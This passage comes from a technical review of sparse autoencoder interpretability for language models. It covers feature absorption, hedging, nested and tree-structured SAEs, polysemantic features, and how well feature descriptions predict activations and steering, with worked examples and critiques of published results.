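The metric treats the probe's direction as the correct direction for a letter, which can be questioned because a probe learns whatever direction best separates the labeled words. If "short" is among the training words, the probe's direction may include a little of what is specific to "short", so some similarity between that direction and a feature for "short" is unsurprising. The cosine threshold of 0.025 doesn't help much, because about one in nine random directions in a space of this size would pass it. Most of the evidence for an absorption therefore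 comes from the requirement that a single feature have a dominant effect on the answer.

That requirement shows that the model uses the feature to spell the word, but not that the model has one general direction for "begins with S" that the SAE should have found. The model might store the first letters of some common words separately, in which case the "S" feature's inactivity on "short" would reflect how the model works.

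The objection affects the explanation more than the practical conclusion. Whatever units the model itself uses, the feature looks like a detector for words beginning with "S" but misses some that a simple classifier on the same activations finds.

### Writing new examples and counting misses

For most features, nobody has a list of the cases they should cover, so Tian and colleagues tested features on newly written text. They took 15 examples on which a feature fires, marked the activating tokens, and had GPT-4.1 mini write ten new texts with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. The prompt did not include a written description of the feature. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

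The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 1 million features. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 were suitable for the test, and most of these had high sensitivity. But 82 of the 1,347 features with description scores of at least 0.9 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Chance alone cannot explain this, because if all 1,347 had a true sensitivity of 0.9, only about two would be expected to score 0.5 or lower with ten texts each. Across all tested features, the correlation between sensitivity and description score was just 0.24.

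A low score could also mean that the new texts were bad imitations. To check this, human annotators compared single texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, they judged 79 percent to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of real activating texts. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated, so most of the failures were real misses. A few may have occurred because the relevant word came very early in the text, where features failed more often. This might explain three of the eight features that had high description scores but never fired on the new texts.

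Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries became wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with 1 million. SAEs with a higher L0 had somewhat higher sensitivity. Both trends remained when Tian and colleagues corrected for how often features fire, and sensitivity also fell with width in all seven SAE designs they tested. Absorption would produce both trends, but a feature may also miss cases because its threshold is too high or because it responds to something narrower than its examples suggest.

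These averages exclude the features that Tian and colleagues filtered out, which made up 79 percent of all features at the largest width. The test also tends to miss the kind of gap that absorption causes. If a feature misses 10 percent of its cases, there is a 35 percent chance that ten new texts will include none of the missed cases. The real chance is probably higher, because the language model imitates text on which the feature fires. Given examples of words beginning with "S", none of which is "short", it is unlikely to write "short". The first-letter study avoids this problem because its list of words does not depend on the feature.

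### Hedging, the opposite fault

A dictionary can also have too few features, so that one feature must represent several concepts. If those concepts tend to occur together, the feature's direction becomes a mixture of them. Follow-up work led by Chanin in 2025 called this fault "hedging", and Shi and colleagues list it with splitting and absorption among the documented failures of SAEs.

Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions a and b each occur alone on 5 percent of tokens and occur together on another 5 percent, and the dictionary has room for only one feature. If its direction is a, the reconstruction misses b completely on 10 percent of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.10. If its direction is halfway between a and b, the error is 0 when both occur and 0.5 when only one does, for an average of 0.05. Unless the sparsity penalty is very strong, the halfway direction has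 the lower loss.

A feature that mixes two concepts fires on cases it should not cover. A third of its activations are wrong if someone reads it as a feature for concept a. It fires most strongly on tokens with both concepts, so its top examples might suggest a single concept that combines the two.

The pressure for sparsity causes absorption, and reconstruction error causes hedging. Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries and hedging in narrower ones, so changing the width tends to reduce one problem and worsen the other.

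### A badly chosen L0

A dictionary with enough features can still mix concepts if L0 is wrong. For example, a TopK SAE might have a feature for each of the same two concepts but let only one fire per token. If the feature directions are correct, the SAE misses one concept whenever both occur, and its average error is 0.05. Turning each direction 22.5 degrees toward the other lowers the error to about 0.03. The feature for a then has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with a and 0.38 with b.

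If L0 is too high, training may not favor the correct directions. Suppose the features for a and b may both fire on every token. Their directions can then turn away from each other by any angle below 45 degrees, and some combination of positive strengths will still rebuild every token exactly. The feature for b then fires even on tokens that contain only a.

Chanin and colleagues found something similar in features for first letters, which had low recall at low L0 and low precision at high L0. The best L0 differed between letters, so no single value is likely to suit every concept. Someone choosing between SAEs can test several L0 values on labeled concepts and measure precision and recall separately.

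### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders its features and trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest contains only the first features, the next contains those and more, and the largest contains all of them. Each dictionary must rebuild the activation without help from the features outside it:

loss = ‖x − x̂_1‖² + ‖x − x̂_2‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_n‖²

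In the example of "begins with S" and "short", suppose the parent feature is in the small dictionary and the child feature is only in the large one. When both concepts occur, the small dictionary can reconstruct the parent but not the child, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the parent feature did not fire on these tokens, the error would be 2. The extra error would add an average of 0.01 per token to the loss, while the L1 penalty would fall by only about 0.006 λ. Absorption therefore no longer lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 1.7.

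This protection works only between dictionaries. If the parent and child are both in the smallest one, absorption still lowers the loss. The smallest dictionary is also narrow, which encourages hedging. Tilting the parent's direction about 6 degrees toward the child's would minimize that dictionary's own error, reducing it from 0.0100 to 0.0089.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Matryoshka SAEs on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, with nested dictionaries of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 features. Each training step took about 1.25 times as long as for an ordinary TopK SAE, though one training run produced all three dictionaries. At full width, reconstruction was nearly as good as for a TopK SAE of the same size, but description scores, measured by simulation, were lower. The average score rose from 0.57 in the outermost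 part of the dictionary to 0.74 in the innermost, so an overall average is a poor measure of the general features in the innermost part.

Nested training also does not directly affect whether features recur in another run. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a procedure for finding features that do. After each run, it estimates how much each feature in the smallest dictionary affects the model's next-token predictions and keeps the smallest group that accounts for 90 percent of the total estimated effect. The next run starts with this group's encoder rows and learns everything else again. After seven runs on Gemma 2 2B, 197 features had been selected in both of the last two runs. New SAEs that started from these features did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench tests, but finding the features took seven training runs.

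### Penalties on similar features

In the absorption example, the child feature's direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent's, while the correct directions are perpendicular. OrtSAE, a 2025 design, therefore penalizes a feature when its direction is too similar to its nearest neighbor's. This could be a problem for concepts that really do have similar directions, such as neighboring days of the week.

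Jin and colleagues proposed a penalty that also takes account of how features fire across a batch of tokens. For each feature i, they find the feature j with the most similar direction and add

ρ² × (‖z_i‖ + ‖z_j‖)

to the loss, averaged over all features. Here ρ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative, and ‖z_i‖ is the square root of the sum of feature i's squared strengths over the batch.

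In a batch of 1,000 tokens from the example, the parent occurs alone on 90 tokens and with the child on 10. With separate features, the two norms are √100 and √10, which add up to 13.2. With absorption, they are √90 and √20, which add up to 14.0. The total strength, which the L1 penalty uses, instead falls from 110 to 104. The penalty with the factor ρ² rises much more than the norms do, from 0 to 7, because ρ² is 0 for the correct directions and 0.5 after absorption.

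Jin and colleagues show that the sum of the norms rises with absorption only above a certain degree of absorption, which 88 percent of the absorbed pairs they examined had reached. To save compute, they apply the penalty only at every fifth training step and look for similar features within random blocks of the dictionary. With these measures, the penalty adds slightly more training time than OrtSAE, which adds roughly 10 percent.

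They compared the methods on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. All of the SAEs had 65,536 features and an L0 of 100, and all but the last column are averages over five training runs:

| SAE | Absorption rate | Description score | Reconstruction score | Features that never fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.931 | 0.962 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.931 | 0.960 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.930 | 0.962 | 4.61% |
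| Jin and colleagues' penalty | 6.6% | 0.931 | 0.963 | 0.90% |

The reconstruction score measures how closely the model's predictions match its normal ones when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than setting the activations to zero.

All three remedies greatly reduce absorption, but the description scores are almost identical. Someone choosing between these SAEs by description score would not notice that one has five times the absorption rate of another.

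In this table, the Matryoshka SAE clearly has the lowest absorption rate and reconstructs only slightly less well than Jin and colleagues' method. They present their method as the best compromise because of that difference in reconstruction. Their method's advantage over OrtSAE is uncertain because the 95 percent intervals for the two absorption rates overlap. In a single run on Llama 3 8B, the absorption rates were 3.5 percent for Matryoshka, 4.1 percent for their method and 9.8 percent for OrtSAE.

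Doubling the strength of the penalty reduced absorption slightly further but made reconstruction worse. When Jin and colleagues removed the factor ρ², so that the penalty applied to neighbors regardless of how similar they were, the reconstruction score fell to 0.84 and the description score rose to 0.99. The resulting dictionary was the most readable in their experiments but preserved the model's behavior worst.

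### Features arranged in a tree

A more direct approach is to require the parent feature to fire whenever the child does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each specific feature to a more general parent and sets the specific feature to zero whenever its parent doesn't fire. In the example, if the parent didn't fire on "short", the "short" feature would be set to zero too, and the SAE would rebuild neither concept. The parent could still meet this requirement by firing very weakly, which would contribute little to rebuilding the activation. To discourage this, the features up to each level of the tree must rebuild the activation on their own, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

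The SAE has to learn the tree during training. At regular intervals, the program takes specific features that have stopped firing and assigns them to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

On GPT-2 small, with 24,000 features, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and much less than TopK SAEs. Their description scores were similar to those of Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than both. The main drawback is that many features never fire, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the Tree SAE's rigid structure.

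Forcing a parent feature to fire whenever its child does can replace missed cases with false alarms, because the parent may not be a more general version of the child. In one SAE, a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active whenever a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to be similar to that of a probe for the child concept. Tree SAEs had more pairs that passed both tests than the other designs, but some of the pairs in their trees still failed.

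### Checking a feature in a finished SAE

Most people use SAEs trained by someone else, so they cannot change the loss. They can still look for gaps by collecting text that contains the concept, without using the feature to find the text. If the feature fires on 270 of 300 such texts, its sensitivity is about 90 percent, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points.

A feature can score well overall and still miss one part of the concept entirely. Suppose the 300 texts cover 20 subtopics with 15 texts each. A feature that misses all 15 texts in one subtopic loses only 5 percentage points overall. Absorption tends to produce this pattern because each absorbing feature takes over one specific kind of case, so it is worth reporting misses by subtopic, or by word when the cases are single words.

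The SAE's weights may also help detect absorption. In the example, the parent and child features have similar directions, but the parent's encoder row has a negative dot product with the child's. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for this kind of mismatch, which requires no labeled text, but warn that it can have other causes, so each pair needs a check on real text.

A user who knows which features are the absorbing ones can group them with the general feature under one name, as with the pieces of a split concept. In the two-feature example, the group then covers every case. For a concept such as "begins with S", the group might need a separate feature for every common word that the general feature misses.

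## Features with more than one meaning

A feature that fires on every case of a concept may also fire on text that has nothing to do with it. Readability scores might seem well suited to catching this, since the unwanted cases are among the text that activates the feature, but they often miss it. It helps to distinguish four cases:

- The feature has unrelated meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles.
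- A second meaning appears only at weak activation. For example, a feature might fire strongly on chess openings and weakly on cooking instructions.
- The feature is a composite of properties that usually occur together, such as recipes and amounts. The Einstein feature that Leask and colleagues broke down into scientists, Germany and other parts may be a real example.
- The feature fires on a word with several senses, such as "space" for both the universe and a gap. Here the word itself is ambiguous, and a good dictionary should separate its senses.

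### What scores do with two meanings

Li and colleagues' coherence score is the average cosine between the embeddings of a feature's ten top tokens, which form 45 pairs. Suppose two tokens have a cosine of 0.8 if they belong to the same meaning and 0.1 if they don't:

| Top ten tokens | Pairs within a meaning | Pairs across meanings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meaning | 45 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Nine of one meaning, one of another | 36 | 9 | 0.66 |
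| Five of each | 20 | 25 | 0.41 |
| One meaning, with a second only at weak activation | 45 | 0 | 0.80 |

The score drops when both meanings reach the top ten tokens, but a feature with one meaning can also score low. Liu and Deng's feature for "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" had one clear meaning and an average cosine of 0.42. Looking at all 45 cosines helps to distinguish a mixed feature from a broad one, since an even mix has some near 0.8 and others near 0.1, while a broad concept may have most of them near 0.4. In the last row, however, no calculation on the top ten tokens can reveal the second meaning, even if it accounts for most of the feature's activations.

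Description scores can also be too high. Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of active and inactive passages and receives the description "mentions of Socrates" for the feature that also fires on Los Angeles. If the two meanings are equally common, the judge can get half of the active passages and all of the inactive ones right, for an accuracy of 75 percent. If Los Angeles accounts for a tenth of the active passages, the accuracy is 95 percent.

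*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* provides indirect evidence that the meaning of many features changes with activation strength. Its results for passages from different deciles of activation strength rule out the possibility that most features are on-off signals with a single meaning. They do not show how many features have a second meaning, since a feature may also activate more strongly when the same concept is present to a greater degree.

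### Why composites form

A composite feature can be the best solution to the training problem. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, studied a simplified model in which each concept is either present or absent, and the concepts have perpendicular directions of length one. In this model, a feature's direction is either one concept's direction or the sum of several.

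Suppose a dictionary has room for only one feature to represent recipes and amounts. The two concepts occur together on 3 percent of tokens, recipes alone on 2 percent, and amounts alone on 1 percent. A feature for recipes leaves out amounts on 4 percent of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.04. A feature for amounts leaves out recipes on 5 percent, for an error of 0.05. A joint feature has no error when both occur and an error of 1 when only one does, so its average error is 0.03. In general, replacing a concept's own feature with a joint one lowers the error if the concept occurs more often with its partner than without it.

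Hedging has the same cause, but adding features does not always remove composites, because a low L0 also makes them more likely. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports this effect in artificial data with a true L0 of 2.0. The further the SAE's L0 fell below 2.0, the more its features mixed correlated concepts, and below 1.7 they barely resembled the true features.

Mencattini and colleagues argue that whether concepts mix in one feature depends on how often they occur together, not on how strongly they are correlated. They give one example of mixing with zero correlation and another of strong correlation without mixing. They conclude that reducing composites requires attending to the training data as well as the SAE's design.

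They also used their theory to test SAEBench's metrics. According to the theory, the least mixing an SAE can achieve falls as its L0 or its error is allowed to rise, so an SAE with both lower L0 and lower error than another should have more mixed features. For TopK SAEs on Gemma, description scores contradicted this prediction in 89 percent of such pairs, compared with 50 percent for a score unrelated to mixing. This is a reason for caution about description scores, but it does not prove them wrong. The theory concerns the best possible SAE of a given kind, and a wider or better-trained SAE could have lower L0, lower error and less mixing than another.

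### A test with ambiguous words

Ambiguous words can be used to test for mixed meanings with known answers. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in half the pairs and different senses in the rest. For example, "space" has different senses in a sentence about astronauts and in one about the gap between someone's teeth. They recorded which SAE feature fired most strongly on the word in each sentence. Ideally, this feature is the same in both sentences if and only if the word has the same sense in both.

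Recall is the share of same-sense pairs with the same strongest feature, and specificity is the share of different-sense pairs with different strongest features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest feature that have the same sense. In layer 4 of GPT-2 small, F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 for a ReLU SAE, 0.66 to 0.67 for JumpReLU and 0.62 to 0.66 for TopK. JumpReLU and TopK scored lower even though they were designed to improve the trade-off between reconstruction error and L0, so Minegishi and colleagues conclude that improving this trade-off does not necessarily improve the separation of senses.

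The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. If the same feature fired most strongly for every word, recall would be 1 and precision 0.5, giving an F1 of 0.67, at least as high as every JumpReLU and TopK score. One TopK SAE's reported recall of 0.62 and precision of 0.69 imply that it classified 67 percent of all pairs correctly. A ReLU SAE of the same width has a reported accuracy of 66 percent, so the ranking depends heavily on the use of F1.

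The SAEs were also much less sparse than usual. The ReLU SAE averaged 531 active features per token and the JumpReLU SAEs more than 700, in a model whose activations have only 768 dimensions. The ranking may not hold for SAEs that average 50 or 100 active features per token.

Results by layer also suggest that reconstruction error is a poor guide to meaning. Specificity improved from about layer 6 of 12, although reconstruction error and L0 got worse in the deeper layers. The improvement in specificity makes sense if the model needs several layers to work out a word's sense from context. Of the three places tested within layer 4, the attention output had the highest specificity but a lower F1 than the MLP output or the residual stream. High specificity alone means little, since an SAE that activated features at random would score almost 1.

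Accuracy mostly rose with wider dictionaries. In layer 4, it rose from 60 percent with eight times as many features as dimensions to 67 percent with 64 times as many, then leveled off. In layer 6, it was still rising at 128 times as many.

Results varied among published SAEs. For one on GPT-2 small, the strongest feature was the same in 94 percent of same-sense pairs and 62 percent of different-sense pairs. For one on Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 74 and 70 percent, so the strongest feature barely distinguished the senses. The SAE may still separate them, because the strongest feature might represent the word "space" in any sense while weaker features indicate which sense it has. A fairer test would compare all the active features.

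### Giving a feature several descriptions

Most methods produce one description per feature, which can hide a second meaning. The method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) produces five descriptions. It samples 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 percent of a feature's activations, converts each excerpt to a vector and groups the vectors into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from the 20 excerpts with the highest activations. The more similar the five descriptions are, the more likely the feature is to have one meaning.

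PRISM's results do not show what share of features need more than one description, because it always makes five clusters and sets no cutoff for how different their descriptions must be. It can also split a feature that has one meaning, because the vectors represent whole excerpts of up to 512 tokens. For example, a feature that fires on the word "a" in any text could receive five descriptions of different topics. This might have happened with a neuron in GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it include amounts, personal experiences, and indefinite articles before nouns.

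To test the descriptions, a language model wrote text that fitted each one. For 60 GPT-2 XL neurons, text based on the best of PRISM's five descriptions activated the neuron more strongly than random text 85 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for OpenAI's single description. Part of this advantage comes from having five attempts. The average PRISM description scored 65 percent, as did the best of five descriptions taken from other neurons.

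SAE features scored much lower even with the best description, at 57 percent for GPT-2 small and 54 percent for Gemma Scope. The scoring formula may partly explain this, because it counts a tie as a failure and SAE features often tie by not activating on either text. Of all the units tested, Gemma Scope's features had the most similar descriptions within each feature, which would normally suggest that each has a single meaning. But this is weak evidence when the descriptions barely predict what activates the features.

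### Features that fire on a large share of tokens

Some features fire so often that the text activating them seems to have nothing in common. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To test whether these features are accidents of training, they removed these features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE, which learned almost no very frequent features. When they removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, the frequent ones appeared as usual, so the frequent features reflect something in the model's activations.

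Most features that fire on over 30 percent of tokens are paired with another feature that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. A feature's strength cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Such a pair is easier to interpret as a single scale.

Sun and colleagues found simple functions for some of these features. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in". Near the end of the model, one feature fires on 16 percent of tokens and promotes next tokens that begin with "R", and a pair of features tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token. A reader who saw only the text that activates these last three features would probably think they had many meanings. Fewer than half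 of the very frequent features have an explanation so far, and some may be mixtures of rarer ones.

The most unusual features seem to change their meaning from one text to another. In one text, a pair of features in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one feature or the other while the model continued a text, then asked a language model judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. The judge rated 4 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71 percent when they came from other texts. These features may mark whichever topic is active, in which case no fixed list of meanings would describe them, but Sun and colleagues could not rule out that they mark a general property that is hard to describe.

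Zhang and Wang also found, across more than 600 SAEs, that descriptions predicted activation slightly less well for the features with the largest average share of a token's total activation. A judge used each feature's description to rank three passages by how strongly they activated the feature. It got the exact order 61.8 percent of the time for the top quarter of features and 64.1 percent for the rest, compared with 17 percent for guessing. JumpReLU SAEs didn't show this difference, but it remained when they compared features that fire about equally often. In SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, the top features were also less likely to fire on only one concept. An average that counts all features equally therefore slightly overstates the readability of the features that contribute most to the reconstruction.

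### How finely to draw a concept

Whether a feature has one meaning depends on how finely meanings are divided. In Minegishi and colleagues' data, "space" has the same sense in "an open space in the jungle" as in the space between someone's teeth. An SAE with separate features for clearings and small gaps would lose points for making a reasonable distinction. Zhang and Wang say that requiring one concept per feature makes sense only for a stated level of detail.

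Zhang and colleagues go further by defining a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a feature are a concept whether or not people have a word for it. On this view, a feature is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. Some researchers made a similar argument in 2026 about neurons that seem polysemantic.

Inputs that look unrelated may also have the same function in the model. Zhang and Wang describe two features of an SAE on Pythia-160M, one that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the features fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only seven times together. Adding each feature's direction to the model's activations on the same prompts had almost the same effect on the output (cosine 0.94). A single feature that fired in both contexts might look like a mixture, although it would have one function.

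This argument can justify treating a feature as having one meaning if the proposed meaning makes testable predictions. For example, the feature mentioned earlier that fires on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy" seems to mix several meanings if we look only at the words' definitions. If it detects the letters "buff", it should also fire on "buffalo" and "buffet". If it does, the broader description is right. Otherwise, the feature needs a narrower description or several.

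The claim that a feature represents one concept becomes untestable if any set of inputs can count as one concept after the fact. "Socrates or Los Angeles" would then be a single concept, and no feature could be polysemantic. "Proper names" is a better candidate because it predicts that the feature also fires on Plato and Chicago. A claim that the inputs share a function needs the same kind of test, so researchers should state the expected effect before they measure it.

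### Testing a feature for several meanings

1. Sample passages from the whole range of activation strengths. If a second meaning accounts for 10 percent of the sample, 100 passages have a 98 percent chance of including at least five examples of it.
2. Cluster the passages by the activating token and its immediate context, as well as by topic. Try several numbers of clusters, including one.
3. Describe each cluster separately, then look for one description that covers them all. Test it on new passages, including some that it covers but none of the clusters contains.
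4. Remove the feature on passages from each cluster and record how the scores of all possible next tokens change. If the feature has one function, the changes should be about as similar between clusters as within them.

The last step works best in early and middle layers. Removing a feature takes away the same direction in every passage, and in the final layers this direction affects the output almost directly, so the changes will look similar even if the clusters have nothing in common.

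| One description covers all clusters and predicts new cases | Similar effects across clusters | How to treat the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | As one concept |
| Yes | No | As a readable detector whose effect depends on context |
| No | Yes | As one function, named after its effect |
| No | No | As several meanings, with no single name |

A feature with several meanings may still be useful when combined with another. For example, if one feature fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles, and a second fires on philosophy, requiring both to fire would keep most mentions of Socrates and exclude most mentions of Los Angeles.

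## Whether the model uses a feature as its description says

Most of the tests so far concern when a feature fires, not how it affects the output. The encoder row and threshold determine which text activates a feature, while its effect depends on its direction and how later layers use it. A feature could fire on every French sentence and still not affect the output, if no later layer responds to its direction. SAE training doesn't prevent this, because the loss measures how well the SAE rebuilds the whole activation, including parts the model never uses again.

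### Removing a feature with the smallest possible change

To measure what they call faithfulness, Li and colleagues remove a feature from the activation and record how much the output changes. They look for the smallest change that silences the feature. If the feature is already inactive, they leave the activation h alone. If it is active, they need the nearest point h' at which vᵀh' + b = 0, where v is the feature's encoder row and b its bias. The shortest path to such a point runs along v, so h' = h − tv for some number t. Substituting this into the condition gives t = (vᵀh + b)/(vᵀv), and therefore

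h' = h − ((vᵀh + b)/(vᵀv)) v

If h = (2, 1), v = (1, 1) and b = −1, the feature's strength is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Since vᵀv is also 2, h' = (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0). The strength at h' is 1 − 1 = 0, as required.

Now suppose the model is choosing between two next tokens. If its later layers set the log-odds of the first token to h₁, removing the feature lowers the log-odds from 2 to 1 and the token's probability from 88 to 73 percent. If they instead set the log-odds to h₁ − h₂, removing the feature leaves the log-odds at 1 and the probability at 73 percent. The feature fires on the same text in both models and would get the same readability score, but only the first model uses it.

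Li and colleagues measured the change in output in several ways, including the model's loss, its scores for particular tokens, and the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. These measures correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average, but their correlation with readability was only 0.0 to 0.3. A unit's input and output readability were almost unrelated.

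The formula can give a misleading result when a feature's encoder row differs from its direction. In the earlier absorption example, the parent feature had the encoder row (1, −1) and the direction (1, 0), where the first number represents the parent concept and the second the child. For the activation (1, 0), the formula gives (0.5, 0.5), which keeps half the parent and adds half the child. Subtracting the feature's contribution to the reconstruction gives (0, 0), which is closer to what people mean by removing a concept.

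Faithfulness in this sense also measures only the size of the effect. If removing a "French" feature mainly damaged the model's Python code, the feature would still count as highly faithful. One also has to check whether the effect matches the feature's description.

### Describing the effect

Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring for this purpose. For each feature, they took 40 prompts and cut each one off at the first token on which the feature fires. On ten of them, they strengthened the feature and listed the next tokens that gained the most probability, and Llama 3.1 8B summarized these lists in a short description. On the other 30, the model wrote up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. The score is the average of

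log p(z | text written with the feature strengthened) − log p(z | text written normally)

where p(z | text) is the probability a judge model gives to the description z after reading the text. If the judge gives "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.002 after the normal text, that pair contributes ln 10, or about 2.3.

Amplifying a feature strongly enough can make a model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted the amplification for each feature until it changed the next-token probabilities by a set amount. This makes the scores comparable, but it also prevents them from showing how much a feature matters at its normal strength.

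In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from a random one. The scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Many features that did badly on fuzzing, such as the one for words about reputation, had effects that were easy to describe. The two scores use different descriptions, one based on the text that activates the feature and the other on the feature's effects, so the negative correlation does not mean that readable features have no effect.

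Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the two kinds of description directly. They took descriptions based on activating text from public collections and wrote others from the output side, using either the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or those whose scores change most when someone strengthens the feature. Each description then faced two tests:

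- Input test: a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate it more strongly on average.
- Output test: a judge sees three sets of texts, which the model wrote while the experimenters strengthened this feature or one of two others. The description passes if the judge matches it to the right set, which guessing would achieve a third of the time.

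Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. But the best descriptions passed the output test only about 66 percent of the time for residual-stream SAEs and 45 to 50 percent of the time for MLP-layer SAEs.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23, the two made sense only in combination. One feature they describe activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The other 13 had no clear connection. They compared only descriptions that had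 passed their tests, so the two may agree less often across all features.

Output-based descriptions can also help with features that never fire in a corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens such features promote or suppress to find prompts that activated 62 percent of the silent residual-stream features they tried and 9 percent of the MLP ones. Most of these prompts were a single token after the beginning-of-text marker. The features they activated can fire, but may do so very rarely in ordinary text.

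### Steering compared with simpler methods

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes, in order to push the text toward some concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether SAE features are a good way to do this. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, and had GPT-4o mini help generate 144 training examples per concept. The supervised methods learned from these examples. The simplest, difference in means, uses the direction

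w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

and adds a multiple of w to the activations. A judge then rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F), so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question gets nothing.

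Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features did worse even than difference in means. Developers train these models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage, but difference in means doesn't have that advantage.

However, the design puts SAEs at some disadvantage, because a bad description counts only against them. If a feature fires only on "can't" but its published description is "contractions", the supervised methods learn from examples of contractions, while the SAE method steers with the feature for "can't". The test is realistic for someone who chooses features by their published descriptions, but it is a less fair test of what the dictionary contains.

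### Whether more readable dictionaries steer better

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares description scores with AxBench steering scores for 90 SAEs. The SAEs span three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and each has about 16,000 features. The Kendall correlation was 0.30 (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means that in about 65 percent of pairs, the SAE with the higher description score also had the higher steering score. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs (L0 of about 50) and slightly negative among those with an L0 of 520 or more, although each of these figures comes from only 15 SAEs. Some of the correlation may come from the descriptions themselves, since the steering test measures whether a feature produces the concept in its description.

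The average steering scores were very low, at 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2. Choosing features by their effects helped. One existing rule selects features whose influence on the output fits the tokens they promote. The study proposes another, based on how much strengthening a feature changes the model's confidence in its k most likely next tokens, defined as

C = −(log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_k)/k

and keeps the features for which C changes most in either direction.

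| Model | All features | Existing output-based rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The study reports that the new rule beats the existing one by 52.5 percent on average, but the scores in the table imply advantages of 41, 37 and 13 percent. The procedure also tries several groups of features for each SAE and keeps the one that steers best, which can inflate the result. There is stronger evidence that selecting features without considering their readability improves steering, since both rules do this and clearly beat using all the features.

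Another claim in the study is that readability and usefulness are no longer linked among the most effective features. The evidence is a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's description score and its percentage gain in steering score from selection. This shows that readability doesn't predict how much selection will help, but it doesn't show whether readable SAEs still steer better after selection. An SAE can gain a larger percentage and still end with a lower score. For example, an SAE that improves from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200 percent, while one that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 gains 100 percent but steers better.

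### A partial reversal

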